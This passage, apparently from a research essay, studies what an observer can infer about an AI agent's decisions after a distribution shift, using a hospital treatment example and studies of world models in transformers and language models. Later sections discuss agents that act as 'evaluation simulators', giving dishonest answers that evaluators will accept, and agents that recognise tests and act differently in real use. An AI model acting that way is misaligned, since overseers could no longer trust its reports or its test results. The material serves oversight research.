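A sharp margin is a crude model of error, since it implies that an agent never makes a mistake that lowers its expected utility by more than λ. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use a softer rule in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). Their agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so worse actions are less likely but never impossible. A higher β means the agent picks the best action more reliably.

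Under this rule, a lower limit on the preference gap gives an upper limit on the probability of a mistake. If the gap is at least 0.62, the agent prescribes treatment 0 to at most 0.2% of patients when β is 10, and to at most 22% when β is 2. An observer can't use this model to guarantee that the agent will never give a dangerous treatment, however large the gap.

### A different goal from the measured one

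The agent may have learned to want something other than what the records measure. Suppose the records show a biomarker Y, while the medical agent maximises its own notion of health, Y*. Nobody can observe Y*, but it may be reasonable to assume that the two usually agree. Bellot and colleagues assume that

P_d(Y*=1 | Y=1, Z=z) ≥ α

for every decision and every value of Z. So when the biomarker indicates health, the agent also counts the patient as healthy with probability at least α.

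For the worst case for treatment 1, as few patients as possible must count as healthy on treatment 1, and as many as possible on treatment 0. At least a share α of those who have Z = 1 and recover on treatment 1 count as healthy. On treatment 0, all of the patients with Z = 1 might. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least

α × P_1(Z=1, Y=1) − 1

and the formula for the opposite gap has P_0 in place of P_1. With α at 0.9, the two bounds are 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If α is 0, both are −1, so the records say nothing about the choice.

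This bound can never be above zero, so it can never rule out a decision. The assumption covers only patients whose biomarker indicates health, so an agent that counted every patient as healthy would satisfy it with an α of 1 and would have no preference among treatments. Even perfect agreement in this sense gives −0.6 and −0.8 rather than the original −0.4.

A second condition fixes this. Suppose that when the biomarker indicates illness, the agent also counts the patient as ill with probability at least α. The worst-case gap is then at least

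α × [ P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_d*(Z=z, Y=0) ] − 1

which gives −0.46 and −0.82 in the original example when α is 0.9. In the 90% version, it gives 0.46, and the observer can rule out treatment 0 as long as α is above 62%.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes Bellot and colleagues' result as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the measured utility after the shift. That seems too strict, because the calculation uses the agreement only for patients who had Z = 1 anyway, and the second drug changes nothing for them. The calculation already allows Y* to take any value for everyone else.

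Justifying any value of α is harder, because similar behaviour in training isn't enough. The agent described earlier that wants an unrecorded outcome prescribes treatment 1 in training, just like an agent that wants recovery. But when patients with Z = 1 recover on treatment 1, they don't have the outcome it wants, so α is 0. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training environment, and a training method may produce any agent that does well there, then the method may produce an agent that pursues either goal.

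### Knowing more about the causes

An observer can also add assumptions. The bounds are wide because a hidden common cause might make patients who naturally have Z = 1 unlike those who get it from the second drug. Bellot and colleagues consider the case where an observed variable W accounts for all such differences:

P_{d,z}(y | w) = P_d(y | w, z)

The left-hand side is the probability of outcome y among patients with W = w when an intervention sets Z to z. The right-hand side is the probability of y among patients with W = w who had Z = z without the intervention.

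Suppose W is whether a patient smokes, 40% of patients have Z = 1, and half of these smoke. Their recovery rates are:

| Patients with Z = 1 | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Treatment 0 | 50% | 20% |

Without the assumption, the recovery rate after the shift could be anything from 0.32 to 0.92 on treatment 1 and from 0.14 to 0.74 on treatment 0. The worst-case gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0 is 0.32 − 0.74 = −0.42.

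With the assumption, the four rates in the table also hold after the shift, and only the share of non-smokers is uncertain. Known non-smokers make up 20% of all patients. Bellot and colleagues let the other 60% be either smokers or non-smokers after the shift, so the share is between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1 therefore cures between 74% and 86% of patients, and treatment 0 between 26% and 44%. The worst-case gap is now 0.74 − 0.44 = 0.30, so the observer can rule out treatment 0, even though fewer than half of the patients had Z = 1 in training. (The printed formula assumes that the same value of W goes with better outcomes on both treatments, as it does here.)

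If nothing in the hospital changes who smokes, the observer can use the actual share of smokers, which is half. Treatment 1 would then cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 would cure 35%, a gap of exactly 0.45.

This works only if the agent shares the assumption, and it may not. In the original example, the assumption would imply that treatment 1 cures everyone who takes the second drug, because it cures everyone with Z = 1 in training. Agents with model A or model B expect fewer cures, so they reject the assumption. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the assumption, but the agent would have to believe it.

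A weaker kind of assumption limits how strong the hidden causes can be. Statisticians have several such "sensitivity models". In a simple one, the agent believes that, on either treatment, the recovery rate of the 60% of patients who get Z = 1 from the drug will be within t of the rate for the other 40%. In the original example, treatment 1 then cures at least 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − t) of all patients, and treatment 0 cures at most 0.2 + 0.6 × (0.5 + t). The gap is at least 0.5 − 1.2t, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 even with quite a lot of confounding, as long as t is no more than 41 percentage points.

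### Putting probabilities on the models

The worst case may be a model that hardly anyone would expect an agent to have. An observer can account for this with a *prior*, which gives each candidate model a probability before the observer sees the evidence. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of models that predicted the evidence well. The probability of each decision is the sum of the probabilities of the models that lead to it.

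In the original example, the records don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to each treatment with Z = 1. These six unknown yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations. If all 64 are equally likely, the agent prefers treatment 1 in 42 of them (66%), prefers treatment 0 in 7 (11%), and is indifferent in 15 (23%). Model B is the combination that favours treatment 0 most strongly.

This result is more specific than a range from −0.4 upwards only because it assumes a prior. All 64 possibilities fit the records equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, even after a million more patients. A different prior that sounds just as neutral would give different figures. If every number of recoveries among the three types, from none to three, is equally likely on each treatment, the probability that the agent prefers treatment 0 rises from 11% to 19%.

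Baker and colleagues use a prior that lets the evidence influence the result more. In one of their scenarios, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. An observer might conclude that he hoped to find a Mexican truck. Their model starts with roughly equal probabilities for a grid of possible beliefs and desires. It multiplies these by the probability that the student would see what he saw, change his beliefs accordingly, and then walk as he did. Each step he takes fits some combinations of beliefs and desires better than others, so the starting probabilities matter less and less.

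The model closely matched human participants' judgements in two experiments. However, the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs, so the experiments tested how people attribute beliefs but not whether they do so correctly. Baker and colleagues also chose β to fit the participants' judgements.

The same distinction applies to the probability of harm that Bengio and his co-authors calculate. The data can favour one of their theories of the environment over another when the theories make different predictions about what has already happened. If they differ only in what they predict for conditions nobody has seen, their relative probabilities come from the prior.

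How much a prior can be trusted therefore depends on the reasons for it. If the observer knew that the training method usually produces simple models, or models in which drugs have similar effects on similar patients, that would be evidence about M̂ that is not in the records. Without such evidence, the 66% mostly reflects how the observer chose to count the possibilities.

### Asking the agent

Some agents can answer questions about what they would do. Bellot and colleagues don't use these answers, because they may not match what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues study when an agent's answers can be trusted. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable.

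They illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes. He ignores their correct report and disallows a valid goal, so his ruling is honest but not truthful. Honesty matters more than truthfulness for predicting the referee, because even his false ruling reveals the belief he acts on.

In the medical example, two honest answers would be enough to distinguish model A from model B. The observer describes a patient who takes the second drug and asks the agent whether the patient will recover on each treatment. With model A, the honest answers are yes for treatment 1 and no for treatment 0, and with model B they are reversed. Yes-or-no answers don't always settle the choice, because an agent that expects treatment 1 to cure 80% of such patients and treatment 0 to cure 60% would say yes to both.

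Training an agent to be honest is difficult because developers usually can't see its beliefs, so they reward answers that they judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues show that this can work if the agent's observations determine the correct answer and the agent is capable enough, because its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it also assumes, among other things, that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that matter for the utility.

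But an agent can also earn full reward by saying whatever the evaluator will judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every optimal agent is dishonest. Their main impossibility result concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no bias towards any of the agents that are optimal in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

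The hospital could easily run into this problem. Its feedback is perfect for ordinary patients, because it can check the agent's answers against what happened to them. It has no outcomes yet for patients who take the second drug, and the staff might assume that treatment 1 will work for them because it cured everyone with Z = 1 in training. An evaluation simulator would then answer that treatment 1 will work, even if it had model B and was about to prescribe treatment 0.

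The theorem shows that this may happen, but not how often. It also doesn't apply if something other than the agent's behaviour in training favours honesty, such as a method that reads beliefs from inside the system. For simplicity, Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share a set of variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and that questions are about the values of variables and not about causal structure. An observer therefore couldn't ask directly whether the agent thinks blood pressure affects recovery.

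Another option is to reward accuracy with "proper scoring rules", under which a forecaster does best by reporting its real probabilities. Those probabilities would reveal the size of a preference gap and not just the more likely outcome. But somebody has to see the outcome to work out the reward. By the time the hospital could score forecasts about the second drug, it would have results from patients taking it. Friedl and colleagues add that such a rule gives an agent a reason to be honest only while the rewards continue, whereas developers want honest answers after training ends.

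An agent's answer about what it would do is better evidence if the observer can compare it with the agent's choices. An agent that has correctly predicted its own behavior after several earlier shifts has a track record that a newly trained agent lacks. However, an evaluation simulator could build the same record wherever its evaluators were right.

### Feedback, small samples and rules

Bellot and colleagues list several limitations they don't resolve. One is that their models don't allow feedback cycles, such as blood pressure affecting the dose a doctor prescribes, which in turn affects blood pressure. They warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, and that differential equations may describe continuously changing systems better than an SCM does.

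A common way to avoid cycles is to give each variable a separate copy for each day, so that Monday's dose affects Tuesday's blood pressure. This makes prediction harder, because a shift that fixes blood pressure now fixes every copy. If 90% of patients have the right blood pressure on any given day, independently of other days, only 48% have it for seven days in a row, which is below the one-half threshold. The agent also makes a series of decisions instead of one. *General agents contain world models* covers agents that act over many steps, but not shifts in the environment.

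Small samples are also a problem. In the 90% version, with 100 patients on each treatment, the 95% confidence interval for the worst-case gap of 0.62 would run from about 0.51 to 0.73. For the gap of 0.08 between treatment 1 and the third treatment, it would run from about −0.04 to 0.20, so the observer could not safely rule anything out. Each additional context splits the same patients into smaller groups. Bellot and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods could give bounds that hold with high probability, but they don't derive these bounds.

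The agent may also have learned from a small sample, which makes its beliefs less accurate. Its errors add to the observer's, so if the observer's estimates are within 0.05 of the truth and the agent's beliefs are within 0.1, the estimates and beliefs can differ by up to 0.15, and the gap of 0.62 falls to 0.32.

Finally, an agent might follow rules instead of maximising expected utility. Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system trained never to take an action that counts as harmful, however much utility it expects the action to bring. If the rule only bans certain decisions, an observer who knows the rule can remove those decisions and apply the bounds to the rest.

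A rule about harm is harder to handle, because whether it bans a decision depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose that treatment 0 is the standard treatment, and the agent may not prescribe anything that would harm more than 15% of patients compared with the standard. In the 90% version, after the shift, treatment 1 fails for up to 19% of patients, and the agent may believe that treatment 0 would have cured all of those patients. It would then prescribe treatment 0, although it expects this to cure only 19% of patients and treatment 1 to cure 81%. No λ below 0.62 would allow for this. The observer also can't solve the problem by writing the rule into the utility Y, because Y depends on what happens to a patient under the treatment they get, and the rule depends on what would have happened under the other one.

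## Whether trained AI systems act on a stable causal model

All of these results assume that a single subjective model, M̂, describes an agent's choices before and after a shift. A trained system might instead act on many separate rules, each working in some part of its training environment. Its choices after a shift would then depend on which rules applied, and bounds calculated over causal models might not hold. The theorems showing that capable agents must have world models don't exclude this, because they assume an agent that already copes with a wide range of shifts or goals.

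### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence comes from fitting a causal model to a system's choices in some altered environments and using it to predict the system's choices in others. The fourth switching point in the field was a test of this kind.

In many studies, researchers instead look inside the system by training a "probe", a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that variable.

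Decoding a variable from a system is weaker evidence, because a system can carry information that it doesn't use. For example, nothing in the controller that shuts its valve on wet readings represents rain, but an observer could tell from the valve whether it is raining, with 90% accuracy. Even if a system uses a variable, decoding it doesn't show what the system treats as the variable's causes and effects. The rain-first and gauge-first agents both keep track of the gauge and the chance of rain, and they disagree only about which one affects the other.

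Researchers can also edit the activations and check whether the output changes to match. A successful edit shows that the system uses the variable. But the edit changes the system, not the environment, so it doesn't show whether the system would keep the variable up to date after the environment changed.

### Board games and taxi routes

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board, and the position determines which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that had learned to predict the next move from game transcripts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the transformer was never given the board or the rules. The moves it predicted were still nearly always legal.

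A probe could read the position of the tiles from the network's activations with high accuracy, and editing the activations to represent a different position could change the predicted moves to match. Linear probes did badly, however, and only non-linear ones worked. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". So a probe can also fail because the researchers defined the variable differently from how the network encodes it.

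In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two of these Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two had looked about equally good on probes and checks of single moves. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and recorded whether it still completed the game legally.

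Researchers also trained three networks on taxi routes. They used records of real pickups and drop-offs in Manhattan to generate routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with noise added to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe identified the taxi's current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

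A detour is an atomic intervention because it fixes one turn, regardless of the network's output, and leaves the streets unchanged. The forced turn appears in the network's record of the trip. Someone with a correct map would continue from the new intersection. The table shows the share of games and routes that stayed valid when each move had a given chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

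| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The networks in the first and third rows are not grounded. They learned only from good moves, so their training data contained little information about what happens after a bad one. The other two networks saw a much wider variety of moves and come much closer to being grounded, as Bellot and colleagues would expect of agents that have experimented.

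Even for the random-walk network, only 74% of routes stayed valid with detours at 75% of moves, and only 51% did when the forced turn was always the one it gave the lowest probability. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether it treated two different routes to the same intersection as leaving the same onward routes open. It failed in half of the cases. The map they reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from routes on the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, was far more accurate, so occasional errors could not explain the result. They concluded that the network had not recovered the street map.

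### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) revisited the random-walk network by examining its internal activations. They averaged the activations at each intersection to find a pattern that represents being there. From these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. In each of 200 scenes, the taxi stood one move from its destination. They edited the activations to represent another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of the scenes. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of scenes when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

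The network also had information about streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets. A separate "goal compass" represented the direction of the destination. With the compass removed, the taxi still made legal moves but had much more trouble reaching distant places.

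On this account, the network has a good map but sometimes mistakes the taxi's position on it. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so if the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in the training data met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. Repeated detours away from the destination also put the taxi in this situation.

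The same explanation undercuts the test with two routes to one intersection. In all 146 pairs examined, the network had the right position at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs went wrong later, on the way to the destination.

To test their diagnosis, they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout the trip. With unfavourable detours at three quarters of moves, the share of successful trips rose from 63% to 72%. That supports the diagnosis, but most of the failures remained. Their defence also doesn't cover the network trained on shortest paths. By the same standard, they could identify only 13% of intersections from its activations, and it completed none of the detour trips.

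The dispute depends partly on what it means to have a model. If it means that something inside the network represents the streets, the random-walk network does very well. For prediction, though, M̂ has to describe the network's choices. An observer who relied on the map alone would have expected no illegal moves, but the network made one on about a quarter of its trips in the test with unfavourable detours. These errors were concentrated in situations that almost never occurred in training. Bellot and colleagues allow for imperfect choices with a fixed margin λ, but a margin estimated from training would have been too small here.

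### One law or many

A detour changes the environment but not the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task instead. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions explained over 99.99% of the variation. They wanted to know whether the network could only predict orbits accurately, as Kepler could, or had also learned Newton's explanation for them, a force that depends on mass and distance.

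Researchers trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three did not include distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

A similar pattern appeared in Othello. When a network was trained further to draw the board, it often drew a wrong position that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It seemed to have kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict moves.

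These results count against the idea that a system uses one model for everything. An observer who worked out M̂ from a system's behaviour in one task could not safely use it to predict the system's behaviour in another. The results are weaker evidence about shifts in the environment, because nobody tested the network's predictions of planetary motion after changing the mass of a sun. The extra training also alters the network and may fail to draw on knowledge it already has. The taxi network gives some reason for caution too, because it can still distinguish nearly all of its intersections, even though it represents those with the same legal turns in similar ways, as the Othello networks appear to do with boards.

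### Whether language models act on what they say they believe

The taxi and orbit networks learned from one narrow kind of data. An early result for language models was discouraging. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the answer. But when the researchers gave it two sets of clues that meant the same thing, its judgements about which further clues were possible differed in 79% of cases.

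More recent studies examine whether language models have consistent degrees of belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks.

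If the stated probability is the belief behind the model's decision, it should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects the decision. Suppose a model assigns two groups of patients a 30% chance of disease but diagnoses only the first group. If the disease is in fact more common in the first group, the decision used information about the disease that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy in all 16 combinations of model and task.

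The discrepancies were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A second test was whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. This condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one. The other six were compatible with a weaker version of it.

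Neither test requires the observer to know the model's utility function. Yamin and colleagues prove that any system that passes both behaves like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. However, a system that was good enough at deception could also pass. Their results give an observer reason to doubt that asking the model will reveal M̂, but they don't show that M̂ doesn't exist. The model's decisions could still follow from a consistent belief that it reports imperfectly.

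In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for such a belief without assuming that any one answer reveals it. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model for three probability judgements and 13 decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

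Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. An agent that maximises expected utility would change its decision at a probability of one third in all three versions.

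For the most capable of the nine models, the single number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from the probability judgements predicted the decisions well, and the number inferred from the decisions predicted the judgements well. Given two cases with different responses, the predictions usually ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for versions of the problem, and for whole subject areas, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their equations. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, many needed a higher probability to take a bet than to act on the equivalent instruction.

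This is the best support here for the choice rule. When the payoffs changed, the strongest models' decisions changed roughly as they should for an agent with a fixed belief and a new utility. This is compatible with the result of Yamin and colleagues, who tested whether the stated probability is a complete summary, because an incomplete summary can still predict most decisions. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive accuracy that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses together.

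A model's belief about a case sometimes changed between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models, neither among the strongest, reason about a case several times before asking for a probability. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Each run may therefore need its own M̂. This matters less for the bounds than for other predictions, because the bounds cover every grounded run.

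But an agent's degrees of belief don't show what causal model, if any, it has. The rain-first and gauge-first agents would both pass all of these tests in the unaltered field. An experimenter could tell such agents apart in the kidney cases by announcing that a patient's high blood pressure reading came from a faulty monitor. A model that treats the reading as a sign of the patient's condition should then lower its probability of disease, and all of its decisions should change to match. Neither study made such a change, so they support the choice rule but don't show whether one causal model would predict the choices after a shift.

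### When the system can tell that it is being tested

Announced changes are also hard to study if the system can tell from details of its input whether it is in a test or in real use. Whether it is in a test is then a variable in its context, and the move to real use changes the value of that variable. Bellot and colleagues don't discuss this case, but one can apply their first theorem to it.

Suppose the hospital tests the medical agent on simulated patients. Let T be 1 if the agent believes a patient is simulated and 0 if it believes the patient is real. In the tests, treatment 1 cures every patient and treatment 0 cures none, and the agent always prescribes treatment 1 once it has finished exploring. Using the agent on real patients is the shift do(T=0).

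If the agent recognises every simulated patient, T is never 0 in the records, so P_d(T=0) is 0 for both treatments. The worst-case preference gap is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the tests rule out nothing. The agent could pass every test while believing that the treatments work the other way round in real patients.

By the one-half threshold, the hospital can rule out a treatment only if the agent mistakes most of the tests for real use. Suppose each treatment works as well on the simulated patients that the agent takes for real ones as it does on the rest. If the agent takes 30% of the simulated patients for real ones, the worst-case gap is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it takes 80%, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the hospital can rule out treatment 0.

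An observer could manage with far fewer mistakes if they had good reason to think that the patients who fool the agent are typical. The observer would also need to know which patients the agent believed were real. Asking the agent might not reveal this, because an agent that says whatever its evaluators will accept could deny ever noticing a test.

None of this is a problem if the agent can't tell a test from real use. If a simulated patient and a real one look exactly the same to the agent, its policy is the same for both. An agent that does recognise tests may behave just as well outside them, but its behaviour in the tests can't prove that it does.

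Editing activations might provide the missing cases. Beckmann and colleagues could move a taxi to another intersection on the network's internal map with a single edit. If developers could similarly make a system mistake a test for real use, they could observe what it chooses when T is 0. They would have to check that the edit left the system's other beliefs about its situation unchanged. The edit failed in 7% of the scenes even in the taxi network, where researchers know the true map and can check every move.
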